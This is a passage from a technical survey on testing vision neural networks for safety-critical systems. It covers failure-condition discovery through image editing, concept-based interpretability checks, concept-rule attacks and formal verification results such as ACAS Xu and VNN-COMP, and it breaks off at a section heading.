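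Changing the background caused no failures for four of the seven driving requirements, including the one about a vehicle within 10 metres ahead. Changing the surface around the Martian rocks caused none either. These results are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent passed tests would be. If all ten edits of an image tend to pass or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 100, which is too small to rule out a failure rate of 3%. A broad edit can also leave out the condition that causes failures. When the instruction was only to change the weather on Mars, the editor mostly drew strong winds and the network never failed. Dust storms caused failures only when SeFaR's instruction named them.

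### Did the edits keep the precondition?

On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition (91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars). Separate classifiers checked the driving and rover images, and a vision-language model checked the Mars images.

The green-light requirement had the lowest rates, 84.3% when the whole background changed and 71.4% when only the density of trees did. Even if all 15.7% of the background edits that broke the precondition also failed the test, they would account for only about a quarter of the 63.7% that failed. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some of the rejected images and thought the classifiers had been too strict. But they also found that the green light was hard to see in some of the starting images. Failing to accelerate at a barely visible light is not clearly an error, so engineers should remove such images before editing.

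### Finding influential features inside an image generator

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that changes features through the controls of an image generator, without written instructions. The generator, StyleGAN, has 9,088 numerical controls, many of which mainly affect one visible feature, such as the eyebrows. DETECT estimates which controls affect the tested model most, changes them one at a time, and records a control as influential if the change lowers the model's score for its answer by more than 40%. A vision-language model then assesses, from the original image, the changed image and a map of the differences, whether the change affected the feature that the tested model is supposed to recognise.

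Chen and colleagues compared two networks that detect glasses on faces. ResNet50 was 99.7% accurate and SWAG 99.2%, but only 21% of the influential changes for ResNet50 left the glasses unchanged, compared with 67% for SWAG. ResNet50 reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, for example, and SWAG to face width and lighting. Testers can add each of these conditions to the next test set. Most ordinary test images would not reveal them, because both networks classify nearly all such images correctly.

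A large drop in the score does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong, so these changes are only possible failures. The labels are also less clear-cut than they look. Of the 60 SWAG controls that influenced more than one image, Chen and colleagues count 39 as relevant and 56 as irrelevant, so at least 35 must have received both labels. The same control may alter the glasses on one face and only the lighting on another, or the vision-language model may have labelled it inconsistently.

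### When the describing model is wrong

SeFaR and DETECT both rely on a vision-language model to describe what changed, and these models make mistakes on details that matter for safety. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), several systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, most often erred by misjudging which way a baby seat faced. This error made up as much as 45% of their failures. Newer models probably do better, but SeFaR used a small model with 7 billion parameters.

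*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports cases in which a model answered wrongly even though a simple classifier could read the correct visual fact from the model's internal values. Rewording the question may therefore help, but a person or a classifier trained for that one feature is a safer check.

Engineers can measure the describing model's error rate before relying on it. They can show it pairs of identical images and count the differences it reports, then show it pairs with one known change and count how often it finds that change. Chen and colleagues checked several vision-language models against human annotators and found that the models had more trouble judging whether a change was relevant than relabelling an image.

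SeFaR's next round also checks the model's output. If the model labels a vehicle "blue" when it is really in shadow, painting vehicles blue should cause few failures.

### When a frequent feature is not the cause

SeFaR ranks conditions by how often they appear among the failures, which can be misleading. Blue appeared in 69% of the image pairs that the vision-language model compared after colour changes, yet painting the vehicle blue caused failures in only 11.3% of tests, a far lower rate than for green. This could happen if the image editor produces blue more often than other colours. Suppose that, when told to change the colour, it paints 800 of 1,000 vehicles blue, 100 green and 100 in colours that cause no failures. At the measured failure rates, about 90 of the blue vehicles and 40 of the green ones would cause failures. Blue would then account for 69% of the failures because the editor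 used it so often.

Comparing each failing image with its original can't reveal this, because the original always passed. Engineers should also count how often each feature appears among the edited images that passed. In this example, blue appears in 82% of those images, a larger share than among the failures.

Another control is to have the editor repaint the vehicle in its original colour. If 8% of those tests fail, the editing causes most of the failures that the blue paint seemed to cause.

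Even a condition that survives these checks may be too narrow or too broad. A network that accelerates towards a green vehicle may have learned to treat any green area ahead as a green light. Engineers can test this guess by putting a green hoarding or bin beside the road. If the network also accelerates for those, "green vehicle" is too narrow a condition, and retraining on green vehicles alone would leave part of the fault in place.

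### When nobody has listed the feature

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who list a model's weaknesses by hand tend to notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details. The blanks in SeFaR's trees help, since they led to teal, but the editor still has to draw a feature before the vision-language model can name it.

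The share of failures that remains unexplained shows how incomplete an explanation is. For the rule about the leftmost lane, changing the whole background made 90.3% of the tests fail, while lighting and a pole together made 51.3% fail, so something else in the background probably matters too. Engineers should keep a count of unexplained failures and not stop investigating once they have found a few plausible causes.

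Engineers can also plant failures with known causes, as Attaoui and colleagues did, and see how many of those causes the method finds. Their recommended method found all the common causes but only 85% of those behind fewer than about 18% of the failing images. None of the methods did well on causes behind fewer than 5%. Rare causes can be the most dangerous, so engineers should look individually at the failing images that fit no cluster.

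To find features that occur only in real use, engineers need failures from recorded drives, which they can compare with the list of named conditions. Planted failures and edited images cannot reveal these features.

### Putting a condition back into the requirements

Once a condition has passed these checks, engineers need to know how often it occurs and what harm it can do. Fahmy and colleagues propose using SEDE's rules to estimate how often drivers meet each condition. A high failure rate alone is a poor guide to which conditions matter most. If 3% of the vehicles ahead were green and 10% were blue, then at SeFaR's failure rates green vehicles would cause failures in 1.2% of all encounters and blue ones in 1.1%, so the two would deserve almost equal attention. The harm can also differ. A sensor that mistakes a bag for a child in a child seat causes a false alarm, while a wrong estimate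 of where the driver is looking can prevent the car from detecting that the driver is distracted.

The condition then leads to changes in several documents. The table shows what these might be for two of SeFaR's findings.

| | Green vehicle ahead | Dust storm on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Car accelerates towards a vehicle less than 10 m away | Rover drives into a rock |
| ODD | Add vehicle colour as an attribute. Excluding green vehicles is impossible | Include dust storms up to a stated density, or exclude them and make the rover stop |
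| Requirement | Repainting the vehicle must never make the car accelerate, and green vehicles get their own pass mark | Rocks must remain detectable up to that density, or the rover must recognise the storm in time |
| Data | Add photographs of green vehicles to the training set and a separate test set | Obtain images of dust storms, which the existing data lack |

If retraining does not help, engineers can change the system instead, for example by adding radar.

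Developers should check a fix on different images from the ones that revealed the failure condition. SeFaR edits the same starting images in every round and picks out the features with the most failures, so some of the highest failure rates will be partly due to chance. Developers need new starting images to measure the rate properly, and real photographs to confirm that the image editing did not cause the fault.

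In DETECT's repair experiment, Chen and colleagues retrained ResNet50 on a mixture of original and generated faces, and its accuracy on generated faces near the decision boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%. Those test faces were new to the network, but they came from the same generator as the generated training faces, and the same vision-language model had labelled them. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs stayed at 99.7%, so the retraining did no visible harm, but the experiment does not show that the network handles unusual real faces any better.

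Retraining can also make a model worse on other inputs. In the SEDE study, adding randomly generated faces to the training data of one head-pose network lowered its accuracy on real photographs from 51.7% to 44.3%. After each repair, engineers therefore have to rerun the tests for every earlier condition as well as the new one.

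## Testing whether the model relies on the right features

A network can pass every test of its outputs by relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test data but won't always do so in service. For example, a pedestrian detector that looks for a painted crossing would miss anyone crossing elsewhere.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, added a shortcut to traffic-sign photographs by pasting a small rectangle onto the left of each image, using a different colour for each type of sign. The rectangle covered 25 of the image's 4,096 pixels. They trained five networks on these images and tested them on the original photographs. One network, a vision transformer (ViT), had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of only 0.13. The same design scored 0.92 when trained without the rectangles.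 A test set that included the rectangles would probably have hidden the problem.

Shortcuts in real data are harder to spot because nobody planted them. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) names rulers and dark image corners as features that might mislead a network that diagnoses skin cancer.

### Finding a concept inside the network

Testers can look for a shortcut by examining which concepts a network represents internally and how each affects the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common tool for this, the concept activation vector (CAV). Testers collect images that show a concept, sometimes as few as 30, and random images for comparison. They run both sets through the network and record the activations (neuron outputs) in one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the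 two sets of activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images' activations.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Images with an octagon produce activations scattered evenly around (5, 4), and the others produce activations scattered in the same way around (1, 1). The direction from the second group to the first is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. Suppose the same procedure gives (0.6, −0.8) for the coloured rectangle. For a certain photograph, the "stop sign" score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second. The sensitivity to each concept is then

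octagon: 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1

rectangle: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

A small step towards "rectangle" raises the score seven times as much as an equal step towards "octagon", which should worry a tester.

Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class with the TCAV score, the share of its images for which the sensitivity is positive. If every stop-sign photograph behaved like this one, both concepts would score 1.0, because the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. Testers looking for shortcuts should therefore also compare the sizes of the sensitivities. They also need a significance test, since even a random set of images produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues typically train the CAV 500 times with different random images and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

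### Writing requirements over concepts

Engineers can also write requirements that connect concepts to outputs. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal language for such requirements. One of its rules is that if the network predicts "truck", its internal states must represent wheels more strongly than ears. This rule checks the reason for an answer, because its precondition is about the output and its postcondition is about the internal state.

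They find the concept directions from captions, so they don't need to collect example images. For wheels, they encode several captions that mention wheels with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and average the encodings to get the direction. A linear map then translates the tested network's internal states into CLIP's. Dankworth and colleagues object that this method can fail to distinguish concepts that have similar names or look only slightly different, such as a circle and an octagon.

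Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, test a rule closer to road safety, "heads and limbs belong to a person". They attach small linear models to an inner layer of an object detector to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Every pixel that shows a body part must then belong to a person the detector has reported. The models give confidences instead of a yes or no, so the rule has a truth value between 0 and 1. In one version, with *a* as the confidence in a body part and *b* as the confidence in a person, it is

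1 − *a* + *ab*.

If the network is 90% confident of a leg but only 20% confident of a person, the truth value is 0.28, and the low value can trigger an alarm.

Schwalbe and colleagues used the rule to search for missed people in ordinary photographs. For EfficientDet, the smaller of two detectors, the rule caught at least 98% of the images with a large miss at one alarm setting, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. At another setting, 95% of the alarms were correct, but they covered only about a tenth of those images. The images that broke the rule most clearly showed, for example, that EfficientDet could miss a person whose face was only slightly hidden. Testers can turn such cases into a new slice.

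The rule can be broken even when the detector has not missed anyone, because the body-part models were inaccurate and the rule has exceptions, such as shop mannequins. For Mask R-CNN, the larger detector, the overlap between marked and true body-part regions ranged from 0.42 for eyes to 0.12 for wrists, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Attacking the rule instead of the answer

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a very small change to an image that makes the network's answer wrong. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for a small change that makes the network break a rule about concepts, such as "if red and octagonal, then a stop sign". This attack succeeds only if the network still detects red and octagonal but no longer answers "stop sign". An ordinary attack can also succeed by making the network stop detecting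 red, but then the wrong answer is consistent with the concepts the network detects.

Testing the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign" exposes a different fault. The attack searches for an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign but no longer recognizes as octagonal. An ordinary attack would skip this image because the classification has not changed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding a concept condition never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't make the search easier. In the 2026 experiments, attacks on the rules changed the answer of the small network LeNet-5 for 69% of the traffic signs, compared with 94% for the ordinary attack.

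The 2025 paper suggested that images from such attacks would be especially useful for retraining. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues tested this on the networks with the planted shortcut, retraining each one on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. As a control, they also reversed the attack to make the network follow the rules more closely. The table shows F1 scores on the original photographs.

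| Network | Trained without rectangles | Trained with rectangles | Retrained, ordinary attack | Retrained, attack on rules | Retrained, reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| ViT | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

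Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacking the rules removes shortcuts better than the ordinary attack does. The results support this only weakly. The largest gain, 0.02 for ResNet-8, is smaller than the variation in its scores between runs. Only the ViT's gain exceeds its variation between runs. The reversed attack worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement probably came from retraining on altered images of any kind. Attacking the rules also gave less protection against ordinary attacks. The ViT trained without rectangles scored 0.69 on ordinary attacks after retraining on rule attacks, and 0.87 after retraining on ordinary ones.

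The experiment also shows that the share of rules a network satisfies is a poor measure of its reasoning. The ViT with the shortcut satisfied 86.9% of the rules and the one without it 82.7%, so a tester who relied on this score would have chosen the one with the shortcut. A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically whenever the network doesn't detect A. Dankworth and colleagues accept this and do not use the score as their main measure.

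Retraining can make the concept detectors useless without lowering this score. The detectors for the symbols on the signs, such as the word "STOP", had an F1 of 0.65 on the VGG-16 trained without rectangles. Their F1 fell to 0.015 after the network was retrained on rule attacks, because retraining changed its internal states and the detectors were not updated to match. The network still appeared to obey 95.6% of the rules. Testers therefore have to rebuild and recheck the concept detectors each time developers retrain the model.

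### Measuring whether a concept causes the output

A network may represent a concept correctly without using it. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, address this by changing the network's structure. They keep a trained network up to its last inner layer and add a new part, which converts that layer into named concepts and calculates the output from the concepts alone. Training penalises the new part in three situations:

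- a concept that is absent from the input affects the output
- the concepts that are present do not produce the right output by themselves
- the separate effects of the concepts do not add up to the total.

On two control tasks, Rountree and colleagues swap the internal representations of concepts between similar inputs, one group at a time, and record how much the output changes. For bird photographs, they instead set one concept at a time to absent. The table shows how much of the total effect came from concepts that were present.

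| Task | New design with causal training | New design without it | Earlier concept-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Simulated car racing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the aircraft task, two of four concepts, such as "climb" and "lead pursuit", are present at any time, so an even spread of the effect over all four would give 50%. Yet the earlier design recognised the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy for the two pairs. It could correctly identify "climb" while the steering command depended just as much on absent concepts. Most of the improvement comes from the new structure, and the causal training adds a few points.

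The method depends on good labels. In a separate aircraft experiment, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy in recognising concepts stayed at about 96%. A tester who checked only that accuracy would have missed the drop in the share.

The results also show only how the rebuilt network reaches its answers, not how the original does. In the racing task, the rebuilt network's average squared error was 28 times that of the earlier design, although both cars completed the track. Developers who want to rely on these explanations have to deploy the rebuilt network and repeat all the output tests on it.

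### How concept evidence can mislead

CAVs from different layers can give conflicting results. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on simple shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to raise a class's score when measured in one layer and lower it when measured in another, although the CAVs detected crosses well in both layers. They also checked a network trained on ordinary photographs, and in 14% of cases the effect had the same direction in at most three quarters of the layers.

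A CAV can also mix concepts that occur together. Nicolson and colleagues trained another network on images in which only triangles were ever red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", although the class has nothing to do with colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red. That isn't quite conclusive, because red may affect the network's output without being necessary for a correct classification. A more direct test is to repaint the triangles, as SeFaR's editor would, and check whether the output changes.

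Traffic signs have the same problem, since stop signs are always both red and octagonal. Dankworth and colleagues therefore trained their concept detectors on artificial signs, including impossible ones such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

The choice of example images matters even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed one network with two sets of labelled photographs. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two sets. One was labelled "pool table" using the first set and "horse" using the second. They also compared CAVs for 32 concepts. The CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the average similarity between the two versions of a CAV was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They recommend example images that resemble the model's training data, which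 for a car means images from its own camera.

Even the scores used to check explanations can be faulty. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Each measures how well a description such as "pets" fits the images that activate a neuron. For neurons with a known correct description, they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. In a second test, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall both times. The table shows how often five of the scores did.

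| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only 5 of the 18 scores passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall here means the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. A very common method uses this score by having people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits.

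High recall can hide a safety problem. Suppose a test set has 200 pedestrians, of whom 20 are children, and a neuron responds only to the 180 adults. The description "pedestrian" gets a perfect recall of 180/180. Intersection over union, which passed both tests, is 180/200, or 0.9, which is still high. Only a separate slice for children shows that the neuron never responds to them.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the second test with real broader categories, which addresses the objection that random labels are unlike the mistakes people make. They also stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates doesn't show whether the output depends on it. Nicolson and colleagues consider CAVs usable with care, despite their weaknesses. They advise testers to compare several layers and check that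 related concepts have the expected relationships.

### How much weight to give the results

The safest use of an interpretability result is as a reason to run more tests. If a concept activation vector (CAV) suggests that a network relies on coloured rectangles, testers can swap the rectangles between signs and see whether the outputs change. If the suggestion is wrong, they lose an afternoon. If it is right, they have found a fault that they can demonstrate without referring to the network's internal states. Finding no suspicious concept does not justify running fewer tests, because it may only mean that nobody thought to look for the right one.

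An interpretability result can also support an argument that good test results will carry over to new conditions. To do so, it should hold across several layers and more than one set of example images, and edited images should confirm it. It can't make up for a failed test or reduce the number of tests needed, because no formula converts a TCAV score into a failure rate.

Making a concept rule a requirement in its own right is harder to justify. It makes most sense when the system uses the concept, for instance if a car brakes whenever it detects legs that don't belong to any person it has reported. The leg detector is then also a learned component that needs its own requirements, slices and pass marks. It shares its inner layers with the person detector it is meant to check, so the two are likely to miss some of the same people.

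## Proving properties of the model by formal verification

A passed test covers one input, so the model may still be wrong elsewhere in the same bin. Formal verification can cover the whole bin with a mathematical proof of the form

for every *x* in *X*: *F*(*x*) is in *Y*.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model *F* maps every input in a set *X* (the precondition) to an output in a set *Y* of acceptable outputs (the postcondition). Engineers usually write *X* and *Y* as ranges of numbers and linear inequalities, because the program has to calculate with them. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*), or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

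### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each part. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The calculation ignores that the two ReLUs share the same inputs, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

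Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first ReLU gives 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁. Both differences are at most 1, so the true limit is 1 and the requirement holds.

The model violates a stricter requirement, that *y* never exceeds 0.9, because *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 give *y* = 1. Only 1% of random inputs give an output above 0.9, so 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing every violation.

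Sometimes a better bound makes splitting unnecessary. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, a straight line. Adding this line for both parts gives

(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which leaves the true limit. In larger networks they rarely cancel so neatly, and the bounds get looser with each layer.

### Methods and their costs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two most important qualities of a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. The paper notes that a search that reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but not sound. Ordinary testing has the same weakness if testers treat passing every test as proof.

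| Method | How it works | Sound? | Complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Turns the network into equations with an on/off choice for each ReLU, then searches all the choices | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* ReLUs |
| Bound propagation | Passes ranges or straight-line bounds from layer to layer | Yes | No | Low, even for fairly large networks |
| Branch and bound | Splits the problem into cases and applies bound propagation to each | Yes | Yes, given enough time | Low per case, but there may be a huge number of cases |
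| Reachable sets | Calculates a geometric shape that contains every possible output | Yes | Only if the shapes are exact | Moderate for approximate shapes, high for exact ones |

The categories overlap, and many tools combine several methods. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off states.

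Real problems are often much easier than the worst case. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts other values. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five failed repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

### ACAS Xu: what the proofs covered

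Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB in total, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

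Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. Because the inputs are all physical quantities, engineers could write preconditions directly as ranges. The table shows six of the ten properties.

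| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
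| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, intruder behind, previous advice "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False |

Across all ten properties, Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The 41 proofs of property 1 took 4.6 days of computing in total.

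The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, but the developers decided that this was acceptable. A failed property can therefore indicate either a faulty network or a badly chosen requirement, and someone has to judge which.

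The proofs also establish less about safety than the descriptions of the properties suggest. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Property 5 begins with the aircraft at the same altitude and at most 400 feet apart, which already counts as a near mid-air collision. Proving these two properties checks that the advice is consistent without showing that following it prevents a collision.

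Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that question. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice immediately. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they had to run the networks on only a finite number of inputs. Then they worked backwards, second by second, from every state in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

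Some of these paths led back to a starting point outside the system's 60,760-foot range, so the rounded system could fail. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found cases where the original, unrounded system also had collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the aircraft's own speed. Engineers who prove properties of a single output therefore still need a closed-loop analysis.

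### VNN-COMP: what verifiers can solve now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The competition ran 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets.

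The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. A deliberately simple tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation solved 46%, so engineers can often get an answer without an elaborate verifier.

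The table gives the best results on seven sets. Where the time limit varied within a set, it shows the average.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
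| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Not stated | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The row for vision transformers leaves out a tool called ACT, whose results are doubtful.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems change just one pixel, which makes them easier, while transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer set also excludes problems that a simple method could solve. The share of problems solved is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it does not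 predict what share of a real component's requirements engineers could prove.

### Errors in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug in the way it wrote counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN 1. These totals do not distinguish false proofs, which are dangerous, from badly recorded counterexamples, which mostly waste time.

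False proofs can also go unnoticed. The organisers reject a claimed proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample, but otherwise they usually cannot tell whether the proof is correct. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had already removed most problems for which an ordinary search could find a counterexample, so the organisers could not check ACT's claim. ACT's incorrect results on other problem sets are a reason to doubt it.

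Two of the problem sets address this weakness. One uses logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The organisers eventually want to require a written proof that a separate program can check. Until such proofs are common, engineers can reduce the risk by running two verifiers that work differently and investigating any disagreement.

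### Why pedestrians are harder than aircraft positions

A verifier can use "an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" because it is a range of input values, but "a pedestrian ahead" has no usable definition in pixels. Most proofs about camera networks therefore cover a much narrower property, local robustness. They show that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same however the pixel values change, as long as each changes by at most a small amount ε.

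In the transformer problems, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the values at the edge of the coat may change by 200 steps. A proof for one video frame therefore usually doesn't cover the next. Proofs for the competition's simplified object detector have the same limitation. α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 images that at least one box would still report the object after a small change, but the images were only 52 pixels wide.

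The photographs are also still a sample. If engineers prove local robustness around 598 photographs, they cover infinitely many images, but each is nearly identical to one of the 598. For a new street or pedestrian, the zero-failure rule gives them no more confidence than 598 ordinary tests would.

Making a network easier to verify can also reduce its accuracy. One competition set uses networks trained with recent methods to make verification easier. On small colour photographs, a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer robust for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Classifying these photographs is a different task from finding lane markings, but the results suggest how difficult it would be to prove robustness at a required recall of 0.910.

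### Adding a generator or a camera model

Engineers can get a more meaningful precondition by placing an image generator in front of the network. The verifier then treats the generator and the network as one network whose inputs describe the scene instead of the pixels.

One set of competition problems involves a car with another vehicle ahead. A generator network produces an image from the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools proved this for 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. A counterexample might mean that the second network misjudged the distance, or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

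Another set concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, as TaxiNet does. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Verifiers proved in 59 of 60 cases that the steering output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula. Engineers can then use the formula and its margin in place of the network to analyse the aircraft's movement.

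These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Its two or four numerical inputs can't describe every shadow, surface and type of vehicle, so engineers need separate evidence that the generator represents the images the real camera will capture. They could take new photographs, search for the inputs that reproduce each one most closely, and measure the remaining difference. That evidence comes from a sample, so the overall claim about the real camera depends partly on testing.

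A camera model avoids some of this problem by calculating how an image changes when the camera moves. The MetaRoom set uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate the range of values each pixel can take during a small movement. Verifiers proved that the classification stays the same in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 14 m/s travels in less than a millionth of a second.

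### Verified explanations

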